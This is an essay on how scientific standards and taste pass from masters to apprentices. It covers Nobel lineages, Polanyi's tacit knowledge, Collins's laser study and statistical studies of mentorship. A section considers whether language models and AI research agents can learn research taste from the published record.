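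Lederberg thought the central theme of the lineage was an aggressive readiness to experiment. Its members did not wait for a clear theory and were not afraid of sometimes being wrong. *Notes to 'Apprentice to Genius' by Robert Kanigel (1985)* (2003), a reader's summary of the book, records Snyder's view that one experiment in the laboratory is worth a week in the library. Snyder and Pert also believed in choosing problems very carefully and in distinguishing important problems from merely interesting ones.

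Years after leaving Axelrod's laboratory, Snyder would still sometimes ask himself, "What would Julie do?" The answer was that Axelrod would not waste time on the trivial or the impossible, and would keep the experiment simple, do it fast, and take a flier, meaning a gamble on a long shot. Kanigel recorded this advice, but a student can't learn from it alone which problems are trivial or which long shots deserve a week's work. To judge that, Snyder presumably relied on his memory of many particular decisions Axelrod had made. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this kind of knowledge tacit.

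The lineage's best-known later result shows the difference between technique and taste quite well. In 1973, Pert and Snyder found the opiate receptor, the site in the brain where drugs such as morphine act. They used a binding experiment, which involves labelling a drug and measuring how much of it sticks to pieces of tissue. Pedro Cuatrecasas, a colleague of Snyder's at Johns Hopkins, had already found the insulin receptor this way, so the method had a nearby source outside the lineage. Choosing an important problem and a quick way to attack it was much more like Axelrod.

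Krebs, by contrast, warned against problems that promise a quick result and told scientists to concentrate on those worth attacking. Snyder also wanted important problems, but he wanted quick answers too. The chemist and historian Theodor Benfey observed in *Science's Mentoring Process* that members of Kanigel's lineage also differed among themselves. Some were workaholics while others kept regular hours, and some pursued one goal painstakingly while others took great leaps. An apprentice to Warburg and an apprentice to Axelrod could both have learned to do excellent science and still have disagreed about when an experiment was ready to run.

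The apprentices also valued some things that do not fit under any of the four headings. Snyder says in the Lasker Foundation's *Solomon Snyder defining how the brain responds to opioids* that his time with Axelrod also "imbued me with the science bug". Krebs too ranked enthusiasm among the most important things a teacher passes on, because it makes research feel like play and helps a scientist refuse distractions. Most of the mentors Burke interviewed said that in their own training they had most valued the freedom to pursue independent research. Weinberg's master, Renato Dulbecco, had largely left him alone. Such freedom is not a standard that a master passes on, though it may give a student room to develop taste.

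### Asking only the winners

Nearly everyone quoted so far was speaking after he had succeeded, often decades later. Krebs was 66 when he described his twenties in his talk. His 1981 memoir repeats the passage on comparison almost word for word, in the excerpt reproduced in Today in Science History's *Sir Hans Adolf Krebs Quotes*. He was repeating a practised account, so the later version adds no evidence to the earlier one.

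Affection may also colour these memories. *Julius Axelrod*, Snyder's (2005) memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, opens with his plan to call Axelrod about lunch on the day Axelrod died. They had met some forty years earlier, so Snyder could hardly have known which of his habits he owed to Axelrod and which he had developed himself and come to associate with him.

Testimony from apprentices who quarrelled with their masters is more convincing, because they had good reason to play down what they owed. According to Kirkus Reviews, Axelrod was furious that he did not get sole credit for discovering the liver enzymes that break down drugs, and he and Brodie eventually split. Pert felt that she should at least have shared the credit Snyder received for the opiate receptor. Yet Lederberg observes that every generation in the book acknowledged a profound debt to the others, even while each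 person fought for individual recognition. Hindsight and affection make the details unreliable, especially claims about exactly when or how someone acquired a habit, but they do not explain away the debt itself.

A more serious problem is that almost nobody asked the apprentices who failed. Lederberg told readers of his review to keep this in mind, and added that the missing cases include frauds, which he thought most likely where a mentor supervised too large a group too superficially. Later research has the same gap. *Becoming a Nobel Laureate* describes interviews with 19 scientists who had won the highest award in their disciplines, 17 of them Nobel laureates. Burke also chose mentors by reputation, although she quotes Kathy Barker, who wrote a guide to running a laboratory, as saying that one in three people she talked to had had a bad experience during a PhD.

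Wilson himself is one of the few apprentices who left science and wrote about it. In the late 1930s he was a graduate student at Columbia, where his supervisor, Isidor Rabi, released him to become Fermi's assistant. He called this both the greatest opportunity of his life and an appalling invitation to disaster. He felt no more able to do physics up to "the Fermi standard" than to take over the leading role at the Metropolitan Opera. When Fermi explained their first experiment at the blackboard, Wilson followed for a few minutes, then stopped understanding but kept nodding, because it never occurred to him to ask Fermi to repeat anything. In the laboratory he sometimes had to wrestle equipment out of Fermi's hands.

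As the argument recommends, Wilson worked closely with a great physicist and could see how high the standard was. But this seems to have frightened him more than it taught him, at least at first. His is only one case, and he may have left physics for unrelated reasons, but it shows why the lack of interviews with apprentices who failed matters. If most of them would also say that their masters showed them what first-rate work looks like, then this lesson cannot be what set the winners apart.

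This objection weakens the claim that the lessons caused success much more than the claim about what the lessons were. The argument's second premise is only about what apprentices learned, and the testimony still supports it for those who succeeded. There is almost no evidence either way for the much larger number who never won a prize.

The laureates may also have left techniques out because they took them for granted. Krebs said that technical skills are a prerequisite for success in research, but that a student can learn them from many teachers. A laureate who is asked what he learned from a particular scientist will naturally leave out skills he could have learned elsewhere.

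But some techniques were harder to acquire, and Warburg's were a large part of what Krebs took from Berlin. Warburg had developed ways to keep thin slices of tissue alive and to measure, with a manometer, the gases they took up or gave off. In 1932, two years after leaving Warburg, Krebs used these methods to discover the urea cycle, through which the liver disposes of waste nitrogen. It is hard to see how he could have made the discovery then without them, though he might have made it with another master's standards. Similarly, Lederberg described the work of Brodie and his successors as mainly the application of analytical chemistry to drugs and other substances that act on the nervous system. Apprentices in both lineages learned a powerful method as well as a sense of how to use it, so the claim that they learned chiefly standards and taste is too strong.

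But technique alone does not explain what Krebs achieved. Warburg's manometer became standard equipment in biochemistry, yet very few of those who learned to use it discovered anything as important as the urea cycle. Such a discovery also required choosing a problem that was solvable and worth solving, and Krebs insisted that scientists learn this from the great figures of science, not from books.

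## Can standards and taste be learned without a master?

Krebs thought books could not teach a scientist to choose problems. Michael Polanyi gave the best-known explanation of what books lack in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He argued that skilled people follow rules they cannot state, so a learner has to pick those rules up from someone who already follows them. If he was right, the third premise, that standards and taste pass by personal contact, follows from the nature of skill.

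### Polanyi's argument

The argument starts from ordinary skills. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, pointed out that he could ride a bicycle without being able to say how he kept his balance, and that a cyclist may even be entirely wrong about how he does it. In the earlier book he had worked out the rule. A cyclist who begins to fall steers towards the side he is falling to, and the turn has to be tighter the more he leans and the slower he is going. In modern notation, the radius of the turn is r = v² ÷ (g tan θ), where v is the speed, θ the angle of lean and g the acceleration due to gravity. Every cyclist follows this rule, though hardly any know it. Learning the formula would not help a beginner, because nobody can work out a turn in the time it takes to fall.

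Polanyi concluded that such a skill can be passed on only by example, since instructions cannot convey it. An apprentice watches a master work, tries to do the same, and absorbs the rules of the art without noticing, including some that the master does not know he is following.

A beginner cannot tell which of the master's habits matter, so he has to copy them on trust before he can see why they work. In the passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi writes that the apprentice must to that extent imitate someone else uncritically, and that a society that wants to preserve such knowledge must submit to tradition.

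Christian de Duve reached much the same view from experience. In 2005 he told Web of Stories that research is a craft learned from a master, like the crafts of the Middle Ages, though he could not say what it consists of. As evidence, he pointed to how often laureates had worked with other laureates. He counted six, including himself, among the scientific offspring of the biochemist Carl Cori. Like Zuckerman's count, his does not show what the apprentices learned.

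Polanyi's own example of cycling exposes a weakness in the argument. Most children learn to cycle by trial and error, with quick feedback from each fall, and watching an expert adds little. Feedback in research is much slower. A student who picks a dull problem may take two years to find out, and he has time for few mistakes of that size, so a master who warns him in the first week can help him a great deal. This is a good reason to have a master, but only a practical one. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* makes this more modest claim, describing apprenticeship as far more effective than verbal instruction combined with trial and error.

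Learners can also get examples from people they don't work with. Published papers are examples of finished work, and journals' decisions are examples of judgement. With enough of these examples, a learner might absorb the rules of good taste even if nobody can state them.

Much of what experts leave unsaid could be put into words. A baker may be unable to explain how she knows by touch that dough is ready, and she may also forget to mention that her oven runs hot. Someone following her recipe will fail in either case, but one more sentence would fix the oven problem. Only her inability to explain the feel of the dough supports Polanyi's view that some knowledge can't be put into words, and an observer who sees only the failed bread can't tell which omission caused it.

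### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied physicists trying to copy the TEA laser, a new carbon dioxide laser that, unlike earlier gas lasers, could work at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 and announced it early in 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

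Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, but none had managed it, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. Physicists mostly used the literature to find out who had built what.

Physicists left some of the missing knowledge out of their papers on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. When other scientists visited, physicists often answered their questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

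Nobody thought to mention some other details. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins described a heavy capacitor that had to sit close to the laser's top electrode. People who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold it there. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, and the lead would then be too long for the laser to work. An instruction to keep the lead short would have been enough, but a builder will write it only if he realises that the length matters. One Canadian scientist saw only because of his previous experience that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant.

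The experts also passed on a standard that was wrong. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that conversation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

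A longer article could cover the lead, the inductance and the banister rail, and one eventually appeared with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to build a laser from it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call.

The laser is therefore good evidence that contact helps, but weaker evidence for Polanyi's explanation, because most of the knowledge that Collins identified could be put into words. The contact was also not much like an apprenticeship, since only four of the twelve transfers of information that Collins traced between laboratories involved anyone moving for a long period. Attempts to build a laser after a visit still often failed, partly because the builders did not fully understand their own lasers, and one of them had four contradictory theories of how his worked.

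Building a laser is also a technique, and Collins used it to illustrate a belief about all knowledge, including theory. He admitted that he did not know how to study theoretical concepts in the same way. A laboratory that has missed something finds out when its laser doesn't work, and telephones for help, but a student with poor taste can publish for years without any such signal.

### Written advice on choosing problems

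Some scientists have tried to put their taste into words. The mathematician Richard Hamming did so in "You and Your Research", a talk he gave in 1986 after a career at Bell Labs. He advised scientists to ask themselves what the important problems in their field are, and why they are not working on them. For Hamming, a problem was important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel did not qualify, despite its enormous consequences, because nobody knows where to begin. He thought great scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind, and drop everything else when they see a way to attack one.

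The biologist Uri Alon gave more systematic advice in "How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem" (2009). He suggested plotting possible projects on a chart by feasibility and by interest, meaning how much each would add to knowledge. A scientist can then discard any project that another one beats on both counts. Of the projects that remain, a new graduate student should choose an easier one, and more experienced people can take on harder ones. Students in Alon's laboratory were not allowed to commit to a project in their first three months. To help readers find out what really interests them, he told them to imagine which problem they would choose if they were the only person on earth.

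These are sensible rules, and they agree with what David Baltimore told Burke about good questions being both bold and answerable, but they are hard for a beginner to apply. He can draw Alon's chart but doesn't know where to put the points, because he can't tell a six-month project from a six-year one. He would also struggle with Hamming's test, since recognising a reasonable attack is most of the skill. Polanyi called rules like these maxims, and thought they were useful only to people who already had some practical grasp of the art.

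A student with Alon's chart would easily have seen, for example, that Pert and Snyder's search for the opiate receptor was an interesting problem, and could have heard that the binding method had worked for insulin. But the student could not have judged from the chart or the insulin result that the method would work for opiates too.

Hamming worked out his rules by watching eminent physicists at Los Alamos, and later his colleagues at Bell Labs, and asking why they had achieved more than he had, not by reading a guide. Many readers have admired both pieces, but that isn't evidence that they went on to choose better problems.

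### Models that learn from the record

Language models provide a much stricter test of what writing can convey, because they are trained on more papers than any student could read and have no experience of working in a laboratory. If a model trained on the written record can judge research well, the record must contain the information needed to learn that judgment, although a human reader might never extract it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the problem could be in the model rather than the record.

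Collins would have expected failure. According to Taber's (2013) review of Collins's later book on the subject, he came to think that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to individuals, and that people, unlike machines, can draw on it by interpreting their social surroundings.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the same idea to argue the opposite. Individual reviewers agree with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance, but over decades a field's journals sort its papers fairly consistently. Gong and colleagues reasoned that the published record must therefore reflect the field's taste, and that a model could learn it from there.

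Researchers reduced recent articles in eight social sciences to short pitches containing only the research question and the theory, then tested whether models could predict which of four tiers of journal had published each one. They had trained the models on a few thousand earlier pitches labelled with the right tier, without explaining why any of them belonged there. In management research, 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers attempted the same task.

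| Judges of the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| Eleven leading models without special training (average) | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Editors, individually | 36.2% |
| Model trained to reason in words before answering | 40.3% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four models trained directly on labelled examples | 55.0–59.2% |

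One of these results partly supports Polanyi. The model that learned to reason its way to an answer did worse than the models that only learned from examples, as one would expect if the judgement is hard to put into words. But the better models learned from an archive, without a master, so the same result counts against his view that such knowledge passes only from one person to another.

The comparison with the editors is less impressive than it looks. A journal's tier is only a rough measure of quality, and an article may have reached a top journal because of its data, which the pitches left out. The models had also been given 4,479 labelled pitches, while the editors were judging an unfamiliar kind of summary. Still, the editors' results are some evidence against the view that taste grows with experience. They barely agreed on the tiers, their majority vote was hardly better than the juniors',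 and neither seniority nor familiarity with the topic predicted who would be right.

Most of the untrained models, which had low scores, rated pitches far too generously, and six of the eleven never put one in the lowest tier. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which was better, untrained ones chose correctly between 74 and 79 per cent of the time, and a trained one 84 per cent. The untrained models had apparently picked up some taste from general text, meaning a fair ability to distinguish better research from worse, but they lacked the field's standard for how good research must be. That standard also changes over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 per cent on the new ones, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same model trained on recent articles, and it rated about 50 per cent too many as exceptional.

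Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of journals. They trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper was cited far more than the other. Given only titles, abstracts and dates, their best model picked the more cited paper 82.7 per cent of the time. It had to pick correctly with the papers shown in both orders, so random guessing would have scored 25 per cent. It did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, and even better at predicting which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores. Models trained only on computer science also improved at judging mathematics and physics.

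A general model, GPT-5.4, scored 81.6 per cent without any of this training, so ordinary text must already contain most of what is needed to predict citations. But an abstract describes finished work, usually including results, which a scientist choosing a problem does not yet have. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. A student who relied on such a model would learn what his field will soon find interesting, which is useful, but Fermi was doing something different when he gave up atomic physics.

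Gong and colleagues cite work in which models with additional training outperformed human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience experiments. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), another study of models' research judgement, treats such forecasting as related to taste but distinct from it. This distinction makes sense because a scientist can correctly predict that a dull experiment will work.

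Models have done worse at judging research that nobody has yet carried out. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals that a model had written. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had a clear preference. A second researcher's scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, and most models were close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. None of the models had trained on thousands of similar judgements, as Gong and colleagues' had, so training might close some of the gap.

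To obtain clear preferences, Baig and colleagues had researchers score proposals alone, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Working alone, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Among the revised judgements they felt strongly about, agreement with researchers outside the conversation rose to 68 per cent. Some of the disagreements had been about whether a method would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Counting only the strongly felt judgements accounts for part of the rise, so the effect of the discussion itself is unclear. But to the extent that discussion helped, it did so among colleagues who were free to argue back, without a master.

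### From judging research to doing it

A scientist uses taste mostly in the middle of a project, when an experiment has failed and it is unclear whether to fix it or give up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on this kind of work. They gave the research questions from two unpublished AI papers to separate agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and computing time for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

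The agents did all the engineering. Their literature review impressed the authors, and their hypotheses were similar to the authors' own first ideas, but they dropped those hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signals would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a huge leap.

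Both agents received plenty of criticism from an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. It pointed out, for instance, that a negative result from six hand-designed statistics did not establish a general conclusion. But it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to start again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

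Six days is short for work that took the original authors months, and a new graduate student might well have failed too. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and his colleague Arvind Narayanan add in AI as Normal Technology that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI progress. Two papers are also a small sample. But a lack of time or money cannot explain why the agents stopped exploring so early. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions.

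Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a related test by the research group Epoch AI. AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the published method. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. The comparison is harsh because Epoch AI chose a human success, which most researchers trying to improve on current training methods don't match either.

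The difficulty seems to lie in moving from a general direction to a particular plan. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with the work of human researchers in four fields. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. When experts compared the proposals with papers from 2026 without knowing which were which, the proposals fell furthest short on expected success. The ideas that no human paper shared did worst of all, which suggests that the models' different approaches were not a sign of originality.

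The record therefore seems to contain much of scientific taste. A model can learn from it which topics a field values, which of two finished papers will have more influence, which directions are worth considering, and what is wrong with a draft. The record has been much less helpful for deciding which fault is fatal, how much evidence should end a line of work, and which version of a promising idea is likely to succeed. An apprentice in a human laboratory sees a master make these decisions every week.

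Standards and taste are hard to learn from published papers, because papers describe the route that worked and leave out most of the ones the scientists abandoned. In that respect, the missing taste is more like the capacitor lead than the bicycle. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, and could then say in plain words roughly when each agent had given up too soon and on what evidence. Nobody has turned such judgments into a general rule, and perhaps nobody can. But a supervisor can offer them one at a time, while the project can still change course, and a student can ask for the reasons before accepting them.

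## Selection or training: did masters form their apprentices or find them?

Krebs was sure that he would never have reached the standard of a Nobel laureate without Warburg, but he could not know how he would have done under a different master. He was already good enough for Warburg to take him on, and an able, determined young biochemist might have done well in many laboratories. The argument's fourth premise, that training explains the apprentices' success better than selection or sponsorship does, therefore needs evidence from comparisons that apprentices cannot make from their own memories.

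### How apprentices and masters find each other

Apprentices and masters choose each other before any training takes place. *Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) describes how admission to graduate physics in Japan includes both choices. Applicants for a master's degree submit a short list of professors they would like to work under, and the university admits only those whom one of these professors approves. German mathematics in the 1920s and 1930s had no such formal procedure. But according to Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010), outstanding students at lesser universities very commonly moved to Göttingen or Berlin to take their doctorates under a leading professor.

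Selection of this kind can produce a lineage of prizewinners without any teaching. Suppose the ablest students always join the ablest scientists, learn nothing from them, and become the ablest scientists of the next generation. Prizewinners will then have apprenticed under earlier prizewinners, and each will sincerely remember the master's laboratory as the place where his career began to flourish. The process also reinforces itself, because a master whose apprentices do well attracts better candidates and gets more practice in choosing among them.

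Apprentices often joined masters who had not yet won. Krebs left Warburg's laboratory in 1930, a year before Warburg won, and de Duve worked under Theorell in the 1940s, well before Theorell won in 1955. The prize cannot have attracted either apprentice. This probably strengthens the case for selection, because it suggests that apprentices could recognise a first-rate scientist who had not yet won a Nobel prize. They did not need to be especially perceptive to do so. Linus Pauling, Richard Feynman and George Beadle had all belonged to the scientific elite for years before they won, and any ambitious student in their fields would have known their names.

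The historian Elisabeth Crawford's criticism of Zuckerman raised the possibility that masters and apprentices chose each other only in the United States. The two Cambridge cases that Bukodi et al. examined suggest that this also happened in Britain, but two cases from one university cannot show how much of the apprentices' success it explains. Bukodi et al. also compared the family backgrounds and education of Britain's most eminent scientists with those of other elite scientists. They found little sign that the top group was more socially exclusive than the rest of the elite when they defined it loosely, but they did find evidence of this when they defined it more strictly. Selection at the very top may therefore have depended partly on background as well as ability. A student from the right school or college may find it easier to learn who the good masters are and to approach them.

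### Laureates in their first five years

Future laureates stand out early, as we would expect if masters mostly found talent that was already there. Li, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific elite revisited*, assembled the publication records of 545 of the 590 science laureates from 1900 to 2016. For each laureate who began publishing after 1960, they randomly picked 20 scientists who had started in the same discipline and year.

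In their first five years of publishing, the future laureates produced almost twice as many papers as the comparison group and more than six times as many hit papers, those in the top 1 per cent of their field and year by citations over ten years. Some had already published their prizewinning work by then, but a substantial gap remained when Li and colleagues excluded them.

However, many scientists publish their first papers as doctoral students, so their first five years of publishing cover much of their time in a master's laboratory. Co-authored papers account for most of the laureates' extra output, and the master may well have been one of the co-authors. Talent would produce an early lead, but so would a good problem from a master such as Fermi. To tell the two apart, one would need evidence from before the apprenticeship, such as undergraduate work.

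The laureates' later careers also leave the question open. Like other scientists, they did their high-impact work in runs, but they averaged nearly two runs, while a typical scientist has one. Their runs also lasted longer, usually about 5.2 years compared with 3.7. A head start alone would not produce a second run later in life, so whatever set the laureates apart was lasting. It could have been innate ability or a well-trained sense of which problems matter.

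Li and colleagues compared laureates with fairly successful scientists, not with others of Nobel calibre. Zuckerman had also found that laureates published more than her matched sample, but a closer match can reverse this result. *Do Nobel Laureates Create Prize-Winning Networks?* (Wagner, Horlings and colleagues, 2015) compared laureates in medicine with scientists who worked in the same area, had started publishing in the same year and had the same h-index. (An h-index of 40 means that 40 of a scientist's papers have at least 40 citations each.) The laureates had published fewer papers, but with more citations on average, and had written more papers alone. Scientists with the same h-index can therefore still differ in ways that a colleague or a well-informed student would notice.

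### Masters with matching records

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, made the most ambitious attempt to hold selection constant. They combined doctoral theses and academic genealogies with the publication records of 37,157 masters and apprentices in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Because they could not randomly assign equally able students to different masters, they assumed that able students go to able masters, so masters with equal records and reputations should attract equally able students.

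They therefore formed groups of masters who matched on eleven attributes:

- discipline, gender and year of first publication
- number of papers, citations, h-index and the average impact factor of the journals they published in
- number of students and number of co-authors
- research topic and the rank of their university

Masters in each group had to match year by year on attributes that change over a career, such as citations. One master in each group later won a scientific prize, though not always a Nobel. Ma and colleagues compared apprentices who had graduated under the future prizewinner before the prize with apprentices of the other masters in the group. They reasoned that the future winner already had a hidden skill in doing and communicating celebrated research, which only his own apprentices could learn from him.

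| Outcome for the apprentice | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Won election to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Became a "superstar" | 5.4 | 1.5 |

A ratio of 5.2 means that apprentices of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize as apprentices of the matched masters. A "superstar" was a prizewinner and Academy member in the top quarter of their field by citations. When Ma and colleagues counted only apprentices who had graduated at least ten years before the master's prize, the raw ratios hardly changed, at 5.7 for prizes and 4.3 for Academy membership. The apprentices are therefore unlikely to have chosen these masters because a prize seemed imminent.

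The raw ratios already compare masters with matching records. For the adjusted ratios, Ma and colleagues used a statistical model that also allowed for other differences between the apprentices and between their masters. The adjusted ratio of 2.1 still does not isolate the effect of training from that of selection. The model holds constant the apprentice's own citations, for example, but an apprentice may be highly cited because the master taught him well, so comparing only apprentices with similar citations would remove part of what training had achieved. Other adjustments, such as the one for whether the master belonged to the Academy, remove advantages that may have little to do with training. The true effect of training on prizes could therefore be larger or smaller than 2.1.

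The adjusted estimates are also imprecise. Based on the standard errors, the ratio for prizes could plausibly be between about 1.5 and 2.9, while the other two are only just distinguishable from 1, which would mean no difference. The Academy result is not a separate confirmation, because Ma and colleagues found that the apprentice's own prizes accounted for 74 per cent of the link between master and election.

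### Slow starts and new topics

For about ten years after graduating, the apprentices of future prizewinners published less than the apprentices of the matched masters, and their work received fewer citations, about 28 a year compared with 37. Later they moved ahead. Ma and colleagues point out that early leads in science usually grow, so the slow start makes the eventual result more impressive.

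It also counts against the simplest version of selection, in which the best masters collect the students with the strongest records. But masters might select for something that early records do not show. A student willing to spend years on a hard problem may start slowly under any master and do better later. Graduating before the master's prize also does not rule out sponsorship, because some masters may have won their prizes by the time their apprentices pulled ahead, and a prizewinner can nominate former apprentices.

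These late bloomers also differ from the Nobel laureates that Li and colleagues studied, who were well ahead within five years. The two findings are compatible because most apprentices of prizewinning masters never win a Nobel Prize, so the average for the whole group is a poor guide to those who do. But the laureates' early lead means that a slow start followed by late success, however common among good scientists, is not their usual path.

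Ma and colleagues also found that apprentices did best when they worked on topics unlike their master's and published only a small share of their papers with him. We would expect this if the valuable thing they got from him was taste, which applies to any problem, rather than a technique or a place in a fashionable line of research. The finding fits Krebs's account of Warburg better than it fits Krebs's own work, since he used Warburg's methods to discover the urea cycle.

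The size of this effect is hard to judge because the paper's text and table give different figures. In the text, Ma and colleagues report that publishing everything with the master, rather than nothing, would lower the odds of a prize by 1.5 points on a logarithmic scale, a cut of nearly four fifths. Their table implies a cut of well over nine tenths.

More importantly, part of the pattern may come from people who left research soon after their doctorate. They will have written most of their papers with their supervisor, on the supervisor's topics, and will not win a prize. The model controls for citations, which should remove some of this problem but probably not all of it. Among people who stayed in research, the advantage of independence may be smaller.

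### What a matched record leaves out

This comparison assumes that equal masters attract equal students. Ma and colleagues called the future prizewinner's skill hidden because it was not in the publication record and no prize had yet confirmed it. But people in the field could still have noticed it. Students hear from their lecturers whose work is exciting, and they can see who asks the best questions at a seminar. If a prize committee could eventually tell two scientists with similar records apart, some students could probably do so earlier. One visible sign may have been membership of the Academy, which was not among the eleven attributes. In Ma and colleagues' model, having a master in the Academy raised an apprentice's odds of a prize by about half, even after allowing for whether the master later won one.

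Masters also select their apprentices. A master with unusually good judgement about problems may be an equally good judge of people and so choose better apprentices from the same pool of applicants. Matching masters by their records does not control for this.

Ma and colleagues checked whether the two groups of apprentices had differed in ability. Both groups found their first jobs at universities of similar rank and later trained similar numbers of students. A sample of them had similar scores in IQ data from Mensa. These checks make a large difference in general ability unlikely, but very few people win prizes, so a small difference at the top could matter a great deal.

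Two hypothetical masters each have 100 apprentices and teach them nothing. An outstanding apprentice has a one in ten chance of winning a prize, and anyone else has a one in 200 chance.

| | Outstanding apprentices | Other apprentices | Prizes expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First master | 5 | 95 | 0.98 |
| Second master | 15 | 85 | 1.93 |

Neither master has trained anybody, but the second master's apprentices win about twice as many prizes, close to the adjusted ratio of 2.1, because ten more in every hundred are outstanding. The check on first jobs would reveal that difference in ability only if hiring committees could already tell who was outstanding, and a master who has worked with someone every day may know better than they do.

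The matching shows that the usual measures of a master's success, such as citations and university rank, do not account for the apprentices' later prizes. The explanation could be training, selection on qualities these measures miss, or help with their careers. Since the apprentices started slowly and later succeeded with topics of their own, I expect training played a part, but how large a part is unknown.

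### Early apprentices and late ones

Another approach is to compare the apprentices a master trained early in his career with those he trained late. Any talent the master was born with was the same in both periods, so it cannot explain why one group did better.

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, did this for 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They measured success by the number of students each mathematician went on to train. This measure is odd, but it correlates with other measures of success: mathematicians who published more also trained more students, and members of the National Academy of Sciences trained far more than non-members. To estimate what chance would produce, Malmgren and colleagues shuffled the pairings of mentors and students 1,000 times, keeping everyone's graduation date and number of students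 the same.

They found that when masters trained at least ten students, the apprentices from later in their careers trained fewer students themselves. Apprentices from the first third of these careers trained 29 per cent more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31 per cent fewer. Relative to expectation, the early apprentices therefore trained nearly twice as many as the late ones (1.29 ÷ 0.69). Apprentices of masters who trained fewer than three students trained 37 per cent more than expected, regardless of when in the master's career they were trained, so they were not imitating their masters' low numbers.

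A successful master's later apprentices did worse than his early ones, although they should have done better if fame alone drew the best students. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that the master may have given each student less time as his career went on, or that the most ambitious students may have preferred masters who were still rising. The first explanation is about training and the second about selection, and the data don't show which is right. Ma and colleagues likewise found that apprentices had better chances when their master had fewer students, and that earlier apprentices had better chances than later ones. This could be because masters with more students had less attention to give each one, or because ambitious students arrived early.

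The comparison has other limits. Malmgren and colleagues pooled the apprentices of many masters, so they were not strictly comparing each master with his younger self. They also measured how many students the apprentices trained rather than how good their mathematics was, and a mathematician can do superb work while training hardly anyone.

Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, studied a broader and more recent sample of 250,838 people who completed doctorates at American universities between 2006 and 2019. They compared different advisers at different career stages, so unlike Malmgren and colleagues they could not hold the adviser's permanent qualities constant. They counted advisers as early-career up to ten years after their own doctorates, and as late-career after twenty. They matched students on several characteristics, including their publications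 before starting the doctorate, which should remove some of the difference in ability.

Students of early-career advisers published more than students of late-career ones, but only by about 6 per cent of their field's average. They also received more citations, and their odds of getting a faculty post in the United States within five years were 27.5 per cent higher. Among students who got such posts, those with more senior advisers had better odds of being hired by a high-ranking university, but only in some fields and at some levels of the ranking.

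Students of late-career advisers scored slightly higher on disruption, a measure of whether later researchers cite a paper in place of the work it built on. This is the result closest to scientific taste. After graduation, the advantage appeared only among higher-scoring students, and it disappeared when Hong and colleagues accounted for how disruptive the advisers' own papers were. They suggest that senior advisers can pass on research taste, but students who already had unconventional interests might also have chosen unconventional advisers.

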